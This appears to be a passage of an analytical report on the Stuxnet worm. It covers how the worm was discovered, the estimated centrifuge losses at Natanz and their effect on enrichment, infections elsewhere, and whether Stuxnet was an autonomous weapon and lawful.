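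Langner thinks researchers might never have found Stuxnet 0.5 without the later versions. *Langner's final Stuxnet analysis comes with surprises* (2013), a summary by his company, The Langner Group, states this as certain, but nobody can know that. He explains that Stuxnet 0.5 escaped notice because it used no flaws in Windows. It got in through a flaw in the way Step 7 loaded its own files, and it looked like a legitimate or pirated Siemens project, except that the copyright notice and licence terms were missing. The 1.x versions carried a collection of zero-days, from which any antivirus researcher could tell that the worm was important.

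The differences among the 1.x versions fit this explanation. The June 2009 version had no signed drivers and did not use the shortcut flaw, and it circulated for 359 days after its first known infection before anyone reported the worm. The March 2010 version had both, spread much further, and had been out for only 86 days by then. VirusBlokAda's report mentions the shortcut flaw, so its sample must have been one of the 2010 versions.

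Stuxnet's makers probably lost their secrecy because the worm spread more widely. Each additional infected computer made it more likely that someone would investigate. Ulasen's account supports this directly, because he stopped suspecting an ordinary fault when he heard that many machines had the same problem.

But the makers changed several things at once, and the comparison cannot separate their effects:

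- **Crashes.** The customer asked for help because its computers kept restarting, so a version that spread just as widely without crashing them might have lasted longer. Stuxnet 0.5 also crashed computers, and did so deliberately: one of its drivers forced an error screen and a restart 20 days after installation. A crash like that is easy to dismiss, whereas repeated crashes across a whole network are not.
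- **Certificates.** According to Kushner, in *The Lessons of Stuxnet*, it was the certificate that caught the attention of the antivirus industry, which by then relied on automated systems to sort up to 250,000 new malicious files a day.
- **Zero-days.** An unknown flaw does not always attract attention. A variant of Zlob, an unrelated piece of malware, had used the same shortcut flaw in November 2008, and researchers realised this only after they had found Stuxnet.
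- **Time in circulation.** Stuxnet 0.5 stopped spreading in July 2009, so fewer people had the chance to come across it.

The discovery also depended partly on luck. Ulasen wondered what would have happened if the man in Iran had not been a friend who could message him directly. With so few versions to compare, a different customer or a more stable driver could have changed the discovery dates considerably.

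### Had the makers come to accept discovery?

Langner thinks the makers of the later versions had become less concerned about being caught. They replaced a complicated, well-hidden attack with a simple, crude one. They also left most of the old valve attack in the new code, which helped researchers identify the target. He suspects that different people had taken over, with more experience of breaking into Windows computers than of industrial control. He thinks they were based mainly in Maryland, where the US National Security Agency has its headquarters.

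Langner also suggests that somebody on the attackers' side might have seen an advantage in Stuxnet's exposure. A state can't parade its malware as it can its missiles, and the discovery of Stuxnet demonstrated what such a weapon could do. The United States might also have worried that a rival would demonstrate one first. Langner cites officials' willingness to talk to Sanger about the operation as further evidence that its makers did not regard it as a failure.

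Langner calls it "a stretch" to say that the makers wanted Stuxnet to be discovered, and says that nobody knows whether the demonstration effect was intentional.

Even the weaker claim that Stuxnet's makers no longer cared much about discovery is doubtful. The 1.x versions hid their files on Windows and their code on the controllers, and tried to get past security software. In 2010 the makers added signed drivers, which the June 2009 version lacked. Langner reads the stolen certificates as evidence of how many resources the new team had, but their purpose was to make the drivers look legitimate, an odd use of effort if discovery no longer mattered. The limits on copying also suggest that the makers still cared about discovery.

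The valve code could have been left in through carelessness. Officials who took credit in 2012, when the secret was already out, may have felt differently in 2009. Sanger's account of the alarmed White House meeting in summer 2010 suggests that at least the political leaders had not planned on exposure.

The makers most likely accepted a greater risk of discovery because they needed the worm to reach the plant on its own. This explanation fits most of Langner's evidence without assuming that they had stopped caring about secrecy.

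### Was it the first of its kind?

Researchers and journalists soon called Stuxnet the first of its kind, though they meant different things. Nextgov's *How digital detectives deciphered Stuxnet* (2011) called it the world's first real cyberweapon. Symantec made the narrower claim that Stuxnet contained the first rootkit, a program that hides malicious code, for industrial controllers.

Fast16, the older sabotage malware that SentinelOne found, makes the broader claim harder to defend. In *fast16* (2026), SentinelLABS, the firm's research group, dates the compilation of the malware's two main parts to 19 July and 30 August 2005. SentinelLABS calls Fast16 the first operation of its kind and says it came at least five years before Stuxnet.

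That gap is correct only if we count from the 2010 versions of Stuxnet. The first known sample of Stuxnet 0.5 is about two years and three months younger than Fast16, and its command-and-control servers were registered only 65 days after the later of Fast16's two compilation dates. Kim Zetter therefore argues in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* that the two projects were contemporaneous. She adds that Stuxnet's makers ran a sabotage test in the United States in early 2006 and showed the results to President Bush, who then authorised the operation. A compilation date does not show when an attack happened, and nobody knows when Fast16's makers released it.

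Fast16 altered calculation software as Windows read it from the disk, using 101 rules to find the instructions to change. SentinelLABS could only narrow the targets to a few engineering programs. In May 2026, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed two of them, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions.

Like Stuxnet, Fast16 had to recognise its target without an operator. It looked for a simulation of high explosives and waited until the simulated material reached a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre, which Symantec says uranium can reach only under the shock of an implosion bomb. It then reported less pressure than the program had calculated. In one of its attacks on the LS-DYNA simulation software, the reported pressure would have fallen steadily from 100 per cent of the calculated value at a density of 30 to 1 per cent at 60. Engineers might have concluded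 that a workable design had failed.

David Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security told Zetter that he was certain Iran was the target, though he could not exclude North Korea or Syria. He also doubted that the false results ever made a real device explode or fail. Fast16 weakens the claim that Stuxnet was the first cyberweapon, or the first malware built to sabotage a nuclear programme. Stuxnet is still the earliest known malware that altered industrial controllers to damage the machines attached to them.

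Researchers can only say which sabotage malware is the earliest known, because such malware can go unrecognised for a long time even when they have a copy. Somebody uploaded Fast16 to the scanning service VirusTotal in October 2017. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne found it there in 2019, but he and his colleague Vitaly Kamluk could not work out what it did until they used AI to help analyse it. When SentinelLABS published its findings, only one of VirusTotal's antivirus engines flagged the main program as malicious.

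Fast16 could copy itself between computers, but its makers restricted it to the local network and stopped it from installing where it found any of 18 security products. It stayed secret for a long time, which is consistent with the idea that Stuxnet was exposed because it spread more widely. But avoiding computers with security software may have helped Fast16 stay hidden just as much as its limited spread did.

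## What damage did Stuxnet do, at Natanz and elsewhere?

The usual estimate is that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, a little over a tenth of those installed. Iran gave no count of its losses, so the estimate is based on inspectors' reports on the centrifuges and the motor speeds written into the code. Researchers disagree more sharply about whether the losses delayed Iran's nuclear programme. Nobody has confirmed that the worm damaged machinery outside Iran, but victims there had to clean their computers. Other malware writers also quickly began exploiting one of the flaws it used.

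### How the estimate of 1,000 centrifuges was made

Every three months, IAEA inspectors reported how many cascades at Natanz were enriching uranium, how many were under vacuum (without gas, but usually with their rotors spinning), and how many were only installed. Albright and colleagues tracked these counts and found the sharpest change in A26, the second module that Iran built, which had 18 cascades.

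| Inspectors' report | Cascades in A26 enriching | Under vacuum | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| February 2010 | 6 | 1 at most | 11 |

The 11 disconnected cascades held 1,804 centrifuges. Iran was also removing machines from two cascades in the newest module, A28, while all but one of the cascades in A24 were still enriching.

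Albright and colleagues concluded that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, which implied that they had broken. That is about six cascades, or 11.5 per cent of the 8,692 centrifuges installed at the peak in November 2009. They don't explain how they got from the 1,804 machines in disconnected cascades to 1,000. Some of those machines may have been intact, so 1,804 is probably not a count of broken ones. Six of the module's cascades were still out of use in August 2010.

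The inspectors' counts show that something went wrong, and the evidence linking it to Stuxnet comes from the code. After slowing the motors, the code returned them to 1,064 Hz. In mid-2008, before the 1.x versions existed, an official from a government that follows Iran's programme had given the Institute for Science and International Security the same figure as the IR-1 centrifuge's nominal frequency. The code also sped the motors up to a commanded speed very close to the one at which an IR-1 rotor breaks.

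The timing also fits. Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's nuclear programme, said in November 2010 that Westerners had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago". That points to the middle of 2009, when the first of the 1.x versions appeared. If the worm reached a controller at the start of October 2009 and its counter ran at the full rate, it could have attacked that controller about five times by the end of January.

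Salehi also said that Iran had caught the virus before it did any harm. A few days later, President Ahmadinejad admitted that software in "electronic parts" had caused problems for a limited number of centrifuges. He may have meant Stuxnet, but his description also fits some Turkish frequency converters at the Natanz pilot plant that a foreign intelligence service had reportedly sabotaged.

### Other explanations for the losses

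Officials close to the IAEA said the IR-1 normally failed at a rate of up to 10 per cent a year. At 10 per cent, Iran would have lost about 217 of its 8,692 centrifuges in three months, including about 74 in A26. Ordinary wear is therefore a poor explanation for losing 1,000 in a few months.

A more plausible explanation is that Iran might have made or assembled the centrifuges in A26 badly, so that many failed at about the same time. Albright and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why the machines took so long to fail, since 12 of the module's cascades were enriching by June 2009. They also considered whether the earlier machines came from A. Q. Khan's smuggling network and A26 was the first module with Iranian-made parts. That would have required the network to supply up to 2,500 centrifuges beyond the 500 that Iran and Pakistan acknowledged, and there is no evidence that it did.

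The dates in the table allow for another cause. Two cascades in A26 had stopped enriching by August 2009, but the first known infection with a 1.x version, at a contractor, was on 23 June. To have stopped them, the worm would have had to enter the plant and start an attack within weeks. This is possible, since a controller could attack after 13 days, but the trouble may have begun before the worm arrived. Stuxnet 0.5 might account for some of it. There is no comparable estimate of the damage from its older valve attack, so the figure of 1,000 may leave out earlier losses that Stuxnet caused.

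It is also uncertain whether the speed attack worked as intended. Symantec told the Institute that it had found no code in Stuxnet to stop the plant from emptying the gas out of its centrifuges in an emergency. A safety system that emptied the gas in time could have saved many of the rotors.

Langner says the result at Natanz is unclear because nobody outside knows how many controllers the worm infected. He says the problems in the 2009 inspectors' reports could, in theory, have had another cause. His caution is justified, especially because nobody has confirmed that the plant used the frequency converters the code looked for. The evidence is circumstantial, but Stuxnet is still the most likely explanation for such a sudden loss because the speeds in the code closely match those of the IR-1.

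### Did the losses slow enrichment?

Iran's production of low-enriched uranium, the grade used in power reactors, rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, the same months in which Iran disconnected the 11 cascades. Production then stayed at the higher level for many months.

The counts for A26 help explain this. Both the November and February reports listed six of its cascades as enriching, so most of the cascades that Iran disconnected had probably been spinning without gas. Losing them would have reduced Iran's spare capacity but had little immediate effect on output. Albright and colleagues also suggest that the operators gave priority to replacing broken machines in the cascades that were enriching.

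If Stuxnet did reduce production, it may have done so earlier, when the number of enriching cascades in A26 fell from 12 to six. Between February and August 2010, Iran had to feed in more gas for each kilogram of enriched uranium, which could mean that the centrifuges were working inefficiently. In November it temporarily stopped enrichment at Natanz without giving a reason. *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* (Albright, Stricker and Walrond, 2010) raised the possibility that Stuxnet was responsible. The halt could have resulted from damage or from Iran clearing the worm from its computers.

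By February 2011, the Institute had concluded that the worm had slowed the Natanz plant's expansion but had not delayed "the continued buildup of low-enriched uranium", according to a draft report quoted in Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011). The Institute thought the lost machines might still matter in the long run. According to the Iran Times, it calculated that Iran had built about 11,000 IR-1s, including those destroyed, and might be close to the most it could build. Langner's count of 5,000 spare centrifuges in the summer of 2010 suggests that any such limit was not yet a problem.

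Ivanka Barzashka of King's College London argues in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that even this overstates the effect, and that the 2009 version of Stuxnet was neither very effective nor well timed. She relies on the IAEA's physical inventory of the centrifuge programme, which she considers the most credible public information. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* reports her finding that the plant's performance improved from year to year, including during the period of the supposed damage. She sees no setback, though she allows that "perhaps growth could have occurred at an even faster rate."

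That concession brings her close to the Institute's position. A plant can grow every year and still be smaller than it would have been without an attack. The inventory can't settle the Institute's claim that Stuxnet slowed expansion, because nobody knows how quickly Iran would otherwise have expanded. Barzashka's figures are much stronger evidence against the idea that the worm crippled the programme.

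Barzashka also argues that Stuxnet may have helped Iran more than it hurt, if Iran wanted a bomb. The attack made the Iranians more careful about protecting their nuclear sites, and Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013) adds that it exposed weaknesses that would otherwise have stayed hidden. She also thinks Iran could progress quietly while the rest of the world believed it had suffered a major setback.

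The point about security is persuasive, since tighter security would make a second attack of this kind harder. The point about quiet progress is weaker, because the IAEA kept publishing its counts and any government that followed the programme could see that Iran was recovering. The discovery also harmed Iran in a way that production figures would not show. The Institute thought it must have left the Iranians feeling more vulnerable, because the code showed how much foreign intelligence services knew about the plant.

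The political scientist Jon Lindsay judged that Stuxnet produced at best "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself", according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group in Washington. His *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) sets this small effect against the difficulty of building the weapon. He concludes that such operations can add slightly to a strong state's power over a weaker one, but are harder to carry out than people usually assume.

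The Cato Institute points to Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium, which grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. This growth is weak evidence about Stuxnet's effect, because a stockpile keeps growing as long as a plant produces more than its owner uses, even if production has slowed. The 2013 total also includes three years of output after the losses in A26.

Some analysts have estimated the damage as a delay. Langner has put it at about two years, and Infosecurity Magazine quotes Kaspersky as saying that Stuxnet may have delayed Iran's progress toward a nuclear weapon by five years or more. The longer estimate is hard to reconcile with production that rose during the attack. Two years is easier to defend as an estimate of lost growth, but it depends on how the plant would have grown without the worm and on the number of infected controllers, which is unknown.

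### Infected plants outside Iran

Siemens knew of 15 infected plants in 2010, including chemical plants, power plants and factories, according to Goebel's *Cyber worm found at German industrial plants* (The Local, 2010). The article first describes all 15 as German, but later places only five of their head offices in Germany. The others were in the United States, Asia and elsewhere in Western Europe. Siemens said in September 2010 that the worm had been removed in every case it knew of (*Siemens Updates News on Stuxnet Virus*, Control Global, 2010).

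In 2010 an American manufacturer asked for help from ICS-CERT, the US government's emergency team for industrial control systems. The team found Stuxnet on all of the plant's engineering workstations and on several other machines connected to its control network. ICS-CERT worked with the owner to remove the worm in stages, using a process designed for that network, and checked that it was gone before leaving. ICS-CERT doesn't name the company or mention any damage to the machinery.

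The oil company Chevron is the best-known victim outside Iran. It found the worm in its systems in July 2010, according to IEEE Spectrum, and in November 2012 became the first American company to acknowledge an infection. *Chevron says hit by Stuxnet virus in 2010* (2012) reports that a spokesman told AFP the worm had caused no damage. Mark Koelmel, Chevron's head of earth-science research, told the Wall Street Journal that he doubted the American government had realised how far the worm had spread, and that he expected the harm to outweigh anything the attack had achieved.

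There seems to be no public estimate of the total cost of cleaning up after Stuxnet. Most victims probably had to do little more than run an antivirus program. Computers with Siemens software were harder to clean. ICS-CERT's *Stuxnet Malware Mitigation (Update B)* warned that the removal tool could leave behind altered project files and database tables, and that nobody yet knew whether these would cause problems later. Owners had to decide whether to clean or rebuild such a computer, and had to test any change before making it on a running plant.

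No physical damage outside Iran has been confirmed, which is reasonably good evidence that there was little or none. Siemens, Chevron and the American government all described infections that caused no physical damage, and Stuxnet's target check and trigger made damage unlikely at an ordinary plant. The security writer Jeffrey Carr suggested that Stuxnet might have disabled an Indian communications satellite, INSAT-4B, but India's space agency provisionally ruled this out.

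But most of this evidence comes from companies describing their own infections. Chevron did not disclose its infection for more than two years, and other companies may never have disclosed theirs. A plant could also have had an unexplained fault without anyone checking its controllers. Minor damage, such as a few worn-out motors, could easily have gone unnoticed, though serious damage at a large plant would have been hard to hide once the industry was looking for Stuxnet.

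### The shortcut flaw in other malware

The Windows shortcut flaw led to the clearest harm to people unconnected with Natanz. *Virus writers are picking up new Microsoft attack* (McMillan, 2010) reported on 22 July 2010 that ESET had found two new families of malware using the flaw. This was five weeks after VirusBlokAda's first report and 11 days before Microsoft released a fix. On 26 July, F-Secure's *News from the Lab* (2010) named four families trying to use the flaw: Chymine, Vobfus, Sality and Zeus.

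For years after Stuxnet, criminals kept exploiting the Windows shortcut flaw it had used. Kaspersky Lab's *The echo of Stuxnet* counted more than 50 million detections on over 19 million computers between November 2013 and June 2014. Almost two thirds of the detections came from computers with Windows XP, and 42 per cent came from Vietnam. There must have been fewer attacks than detections. SecurityWeek points out that, because of how the flaw works, separate detections may not correspond to separate attacks. For example, a single malicious shortcut in a shared folder could set off a warning each time somebody opened the folder.

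In 2016, attackers still used the flaw against more Kaspersky customers than they used any other. According to Packet Storm's *Windows Bug Used To Spread Stuxnet Worlds Most Exploited*, 24.7 per cent of the customers who encountered any exploit that year encountered this one, down from 27 per cent in 2015. Security Affairs describes this as about a quarter of all Kaspersky users, which is far too high because most users don't encounter an exploit in a given year.

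Stuxnet's makers are only partly to blame for these attacks. They didn't create the flaw, and Zlob used it before Stuxnet did. Once Microsoft had released its fix, attacks worked only on computers that nobody had updated. The publicity also helped defenders. SecurityWeek's *LNK Exploits* argues that it led antivirus companies to detect any use of the flaw, whatever malware came with it. Flame also used the flaw, but its makers probably already knew about it rather than copying it from Stuxnet, since Flame shared code with Stuxnet 0.5.

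Even so, Stuxnet alerted criminals to the flaw, which they had ignored for the 20 months since Zlob. They could use it immediately because it affected ordinary Windows computers and had nothing to do with centrifuges.

### Did Stuxnet teach others to attack industrial plants?

In December 2010, Albright and colleagues were already worried that countries hostile to the United States might feel justified in attacking American facilities, perhaps with a modified version of Stuxnet. They thought such an attack could shut down large parts of a power grid.

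Much of the code would have been useless against a power station, which doesn't have 164 centrifuges in 15 stages. A command to run a motor at 1,410 Hz would be meaningless to most of its equipment. An imitator would have had to replace the target check, the trigger and the sabotage commands, which were the parts that required secret knowledge of Natanz. Stealing that kind of information about another plant would take a new intelligence operation, which the published code would not make any easier.

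Langner thinks it is naive to take comfort from how specific the attack was, because its tactics are generic. An attacker looks for a physical weakness in a plant, finds the controller that can exploit it, and hides the effect from the operators. Langner argues that people could teach this method in a school and eventually automate it. In 2013 he counted roughly 30 countries with offensive cyber programmes, and he expected all the serious ones to copy the method. He also thinks an attacker would not need a state's resources. He adds that plants were becoming easier to attack because new ones were connecting their motors and valves through ordinary Ethernet networks instead of specialised ones like Profibus.

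Lindsay draws nearly the opposite lesson. He thinks Stuxnet showed how complicated it is to turn malware into a weapon, which makes attack harder and defence more feasible than many people had believed. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies doubts that other countries needed Stuxnet's example. His *In Defense of Stuxnet* (2012) dates cyber attacks by armed forces to the 1990s. The later discovery of Fast16, malware built by 2005, partly supports him, because it shows that at least one group had the idea of sabotage by malware before Stuxnet was public. But Fast16 altered calculations on Windows computers, so it could not have taught anyone how to attack a controller.

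Langner is probably right that Stuxnet's publication saved imitators some work. They could learn from it that a controller would accept altered code from an infected engineer's computer, and that operators might trust a recording of old sensor readings. They could learn far less about how to damage a particular plant. Other malware began using the shortcut flaw within weeks because criminals could reuse the exploit almost unchanged. But anyone who wanted to copy the attack on Natanz still had to find out how the next target worked.

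## Was Stuxnet an autonomous weapon, and was it lawful?

Whether Stuxnet was an autonomous weapon depends mainly on what "selecting a target" means. The code found and attacked controllers without anyone approving the attack, but its makers had decided beforehand what kind of plant it should look for. Whether it was lawful is a separate question, because no treaty bans autonomous weapons as such. The sabotage was probably an unlawful use of force against Iran, however precisely the code identified its target.

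### What makes a weapon autonomous

The U.S. Department of Defense's policy, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), contains a widely used definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that an operator can override still meets this definition if it doesn't need the operator to select and engage targets. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the main definition is unchanged from the directive's first version, issued in 2012.

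In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross described autonomous weapons as ones that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". It said such a weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general "target profile", so the user doesn't choose, or even know, exactly what it will hit, when, or where. Neither definition requires the weapon to be intelligent or to learn.

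The American directive would not have governed Stuxnet, because it excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The first version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2012), had a similar exclusion and came out in November 2012, five months after the last copies of Stuxnet were due to stop spreading. The policy also binds only the Defense Department and, as Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out, doesn't cover the CIA. Whether it applied to an operation like this one would therefore depend on which agency was in charge.

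The directive's exclusion of cyber operations is little evidence of whether a worm can be an autonomous weapon. Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the directive, writes in *Army of None* that the group expected a new policy on autonomy to be hard enough to get through the bureaucracy without including cyber operations. Vignard's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, gives much the same account from people familiar with the drafting. The directive's definitions can therefore still be used to test whether Stuxnet was an autonomous weapon, even though the directive never applied to it.

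The directive's definitions may change. Gallego (2026), a US senator, writes in a letter to the defense secretary that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive, and DefenseScoop (2026) reports a 90-day deadline for the rewrite. The dispute over terms continues, according to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

### Applying the test to Stuxnet

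Read literally, the directive's definition fits Stuxnet. Somebody activated the worm by releasing it. It then selected targets, in the directive's sense, by identifying controllers that matched its built-in description. It engaged them by speeding up the motors or closing the valves when the trigger conditions held. No operator had to do anything between release and sabotage.

But the directive also defines semi-autonomous weapons, which are "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a weapon can, by itself, find and track targets, rank the ones its operator has chosen, and determine when to fire. Stuxnet 0.5 rated the cascades, picked six and waited for the plant to run steadily, but doing so would not necessarily make it autonomous.

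Whether Stuxnet was an autonomous weapon under the directive depends on whether people had already selected those cascades. The directive allows an operator to select a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank isn't specific enough, because a weapon told to attack that model has to choose the individual tanks. The answer differs between the two generations of Stuxnet.

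| | Stuxnet 0.5 | Stuxnet 1.x |
|---|---|---|
| What the target check described | Cascades with the layout and labels used at Natanz | A controller with at least 33 frequency converters of two makes |
| Nearest equivalent in the directive | A specific target group | A type of target |
| Where the code could look for a match | Computers on which someone opened an infected Step 7 project | Computers with Step 7 among some 100,000 infected machines |
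| Likely classification | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |

Both results are open to dispute. Stuxnet 0.5 accepted labels for modules that Iran had not yet built, and it is odd to say that an operator has selected a cascade that doesn't exist. One could reply that the makers had selected the whole plant, including any cascades added later, much as a commander might select a flotilla without knowing how many ships had joined it.

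The word "intended" makes the 1.x versions difficult to classify. The makers presumably intended to damage only Natanz, which would make even these versions semi-autonomous. But that reading makes the category very wide, because it includes any weapon whose makers hoped it would hit one particular target, however loosely its targeting criteria described that target.

The directive's treatment of homing missiles suggests a stricter reading. A missile that locks on to its target after launch counts as semi-autonomous if its crew follows procedures that make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in view when the seeker switches on. The attackers did something comparable when they started the worm at Iranian companies with links to industrial plants. But the worm spread from those companies to computers in 155 countries, and it checked for its target wherever it found Step 7. It is therefore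 hard to argue that the attackers met the directive's condition for a semi-autonomous weapon.

### Autonomous or merely automated?

Scharre nevertheless compares Stuxnet to a homing munition: "A human chooses the target and Stuxnet conducts the attack." He says it has "a tremendous amount of autonomy" but describes that autonomy as highly constrained. His example of a fully autonomous weapon is the Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches a wide area for enemy radars and destroys one without human approval. The people who launch it don't know which radar it will find.

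The later versions of Stuxnet resemble both a missile and the Harpy. Their makers had one place in mind, as a missile crew does. But like the Harpy, the code carried a general description of its target and searched widely for it. It searched for months, whereas a missile is in the air for minutes. Scharre's comparison also relies on safety features that were weaker than he suggests. Stuxnet kept spreading from computers without the right controller, though he writes that it did nothing on them. The cutoff date of 24 June 2012 stopped only new infections, though he writes that Stuxnet would erase every copy of itself that day.

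Stuxnet can be called merely automated because people wrote every rule it followed. Vignard says machine learning will separate automated weapons from those with significant autonomy in their decisions. Stuxnet learned nothing, so by that standard it was automated. Mike Walker, who ran a 2016 contest for the Pentagon's research agency in which programs found and repaired software flaws without human help, uses a similar standard. In an interview with Scharre, he reserves "true autonomy" in cyberspace for systems that can create their own knowledge. Stuxnet's makers supplied all its information about centrifuges and every update.

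Learning is a useful criterion for some purposes. A weapon that has learned its own rules may behave in ways its designers can't foresee, whereas Stuxnet's programmers could have predicted what it would do to any given controller. But the criterion doesn't address who approves an attack. A landmine doesn't learn, yet nobody decides to set it off under a particular person. Stuxnet's makers knew its rules but not which computers it would reach, so they could not have listed the controllers it would attack.

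The disagreement therefore depends on what "selecting" means. If it means deciding what ought to be attacked, people selected Natanz and the code only located it, but if it includes finding something that fits a description, the code did the selecting. The second meaning is closer to the directive's definition, which refers to identifying a target, and to the Red Cross's idea of a target profile. It is also more useful for judging risk, because a wrong match happens when the code is finding a target. Under that meaning, the 1.x versions were autonomous weapons with narrow rules, and Stuxnet 0.5 was a borderline case.

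None of these definitions deals well with Stuxnet's ability to spread by itself, the feature that made it famous. Scharre observes that much malware is autonomous in a sense simply because it copies itself, and that drones and robots have nothing comparable. The usual test does not cover this spread, the part of the operation that the makers controlled least, because infecting an office computer in another country is not "engaging a target".

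International talks have a similar gap. Vignard describes two sets of UN discussions with almost no shared participants. One, under a convention on conventional weapons, has dealt with lethal autonomous weapons since 2014 and has paid much attention to human control. The other, held in small closed groups, has dealt with cyber operations and by 2017 had not taken up human control or the legal review of new weapons. Stuxnet was neither lethal by design nor conventional, so it would probably have fallen outside the weapons talks, and its autonomy would not have come up in the cyber talks.

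The weapons talks have produced no binding rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that in November 2026 the participating countries agreed to work on a possible accord by 2028. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States and Israel reportedly made Stuxnet. For now, a weapon's lawfulness depends on what it does and how people use it, regardless of its label.

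### Was the sabotage a use of force?

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another. The two main exceptions are self-defence against an armed attack and action that the Security Council has authorised. The Charter, written in 1945, does not mention computers. The best-known attempt to apply it to them is the *Tallinn Manual* of 2013, a study by about 20 international lawyers whom NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia had invited. The manual isn't binding, but governments and scholars often use it as a starting point.

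The *Manual* compares the scale and effects of a cyber operation with those of a non-cyber one. If saboteurs had smashed 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz with hammers, few lawyers would doubt that their government had used force. The experts agreed that Stuxnet was also a use of force, but disagreed about whether it was an armed attack, a graver category that gives the victim a right to defend itself by force. Some thought the damage to the centrifuges was enough to make it one.

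That disagreement affected how Iran could lawfully respond. Iran could have used necessary and proportionate military force if Stuxnet was an armed attack, but only milder countermeasures and complaints if it was merely a use of force. The American government doesn't recognise this distinction. Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in September 2012 that the right of self-defence potentially applies against any illegal use of force. By that reasoning, an American operation against Natanz could have entitled Iran to strike back. Iran's leaders had little reason to press the point because they were playing down the damage.

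A defender of the operation would have to show that it was itself self-defence, arguing that a nuclear-armed Iran would threaten Israel and that slowing the centrifuges was far milder than bombing them. The comparison with bombing is a fair policy argument but a weak legal one, because even generous versions of anticipatory self-defence require that an attack be imminent, or at least that the state be facing its last chance to prevent one. Iran had no nuclear weapon in 2009, and Natanz was making low-enriched uranium under international inspection.

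The Security Council had not authorised force either. It had demanded in 2006 that Iran suspend enrichment, and Iran was defying that binding resolution when the worm arrived. But the Council relied on diplomacy and sanctions to enforce its demand, and it imposed the sanctions under the article of the Charter that covers measures short of force.

### Did the laws of war apply?

The rules of distinction and proportionality are part of the laws of war, which apply only during an armed conflict. The United States and Israel were on hostile terms with Iran in 2009, but they were not openly fighting it. The rules therefore formally bound the people who released Stuxnet only if Stuxnet itself started an armed conflict.

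The *Tallinn Manual* experts also disagreed about whether Stuxnet started an international armed conflict. On one view, any use of armed force between states starts one, even if it is brief and nobody dies. On another, a single incident with limited damage isn't enough. The experts also noted that nobody had established that a state was behind Stuxnet. Such a conflict would have been unusual, because for at least part of it one side didn't know it had been attacked.

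The laws of war could help Stuxnet's makers, because they allow a state at war to destroy its enemy's military equipment. In peacetime, a state that wrecks another's machinery breaks the law even if it harms no bystanders. People who defend Stuxnet by pointing to its careful targeting are therefore applying wartime standards when there may not have been a war. Those standards are still worth applying because they are the most developed rules for judging harm to outsiders.

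### Distinction and the target check

The rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at military objectives, meaning things that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction brings a definite military advantage. Even a perfect target check could not satisfy this rule unless Natanz was itself a military objective. Iran described it as a civilian fuel plant. The contrary argument is that an object's intended future use matters in law as well as its present use, and that the Americans and Israelis believed the plant was meant to support a bomb. They may have been right, but a suspicion about what a government will eventually do with its uranium is a weak basis for treating a factory as a military objective.

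If Natanz does qualify, the next question is whether Stuxnet's spread made the attack unlawful. The laws of war prohibit indiscriminate attacks, including those that use a weapon whose effects the attacker can't limit. Stuxnet infected about 100,000 computers, so it seems like a clear example.

The *Tallinn Manual* concludes that malware like Stuxnet, which damages only particular enemy equipment, isn't indiscriminate just because it spreads widely through civilian systems. The *Manual* defines a cyber attack as an operation reasonably expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. Inconvenience and annoyance don't meet that definition, and copying a file onto an office computer in Germany normally doesn't either.

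This is persuasive for most of the infected computers, which were easy to clean, but less so for engineering workstations. The experts could not agree on when a loss of function amounts to damage. Most accepted that it does if someone has to replace physical parts, and some would also have counted a machine that needs its operating system reinstalled. The American manufacturer that found Stuxnet on all its engineering workstations might have had a case under the broader test if it had to rebuild any of them.

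Richard Clarke, who advised three American presidents on security, told *Smithsonian* magazine in 2012 that the limits in Stuxnet's code made it feel as if a team of Washington lawyers had written or supervised it. He said that in the many meetings he had sat through about covert operations, lawyers always wanted to limit the side effects. Scharre likewise reports that some experts took the safety features as a sign that a Western government was involved.

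Clarke's guess is plausible, but he was judging from the outside. A team without lawyers would also have had good reason to write similar limits, because a worm that damaged motors in random factories would soon have attracted investigators. The limits therefore can't show whether the makers had secrecy or the law in mind.

A careful lawyer should also have questioned the target check, because an ordinary factory could have passed it, and some motors running at only 100 Hz could then have met the trigger condition. The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify their target. Stuxnet 0.5 had read the plant's own labels, so a much narrower check was technically possible for the valves. The makers may not have had the labels for the motor controllers, in which case such a check was not feasible for the speed attack. If they had the labels but left them out so that the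 worm would keep working after changes at the plant, they accepted a greater risk to strangers for a better chance of success.

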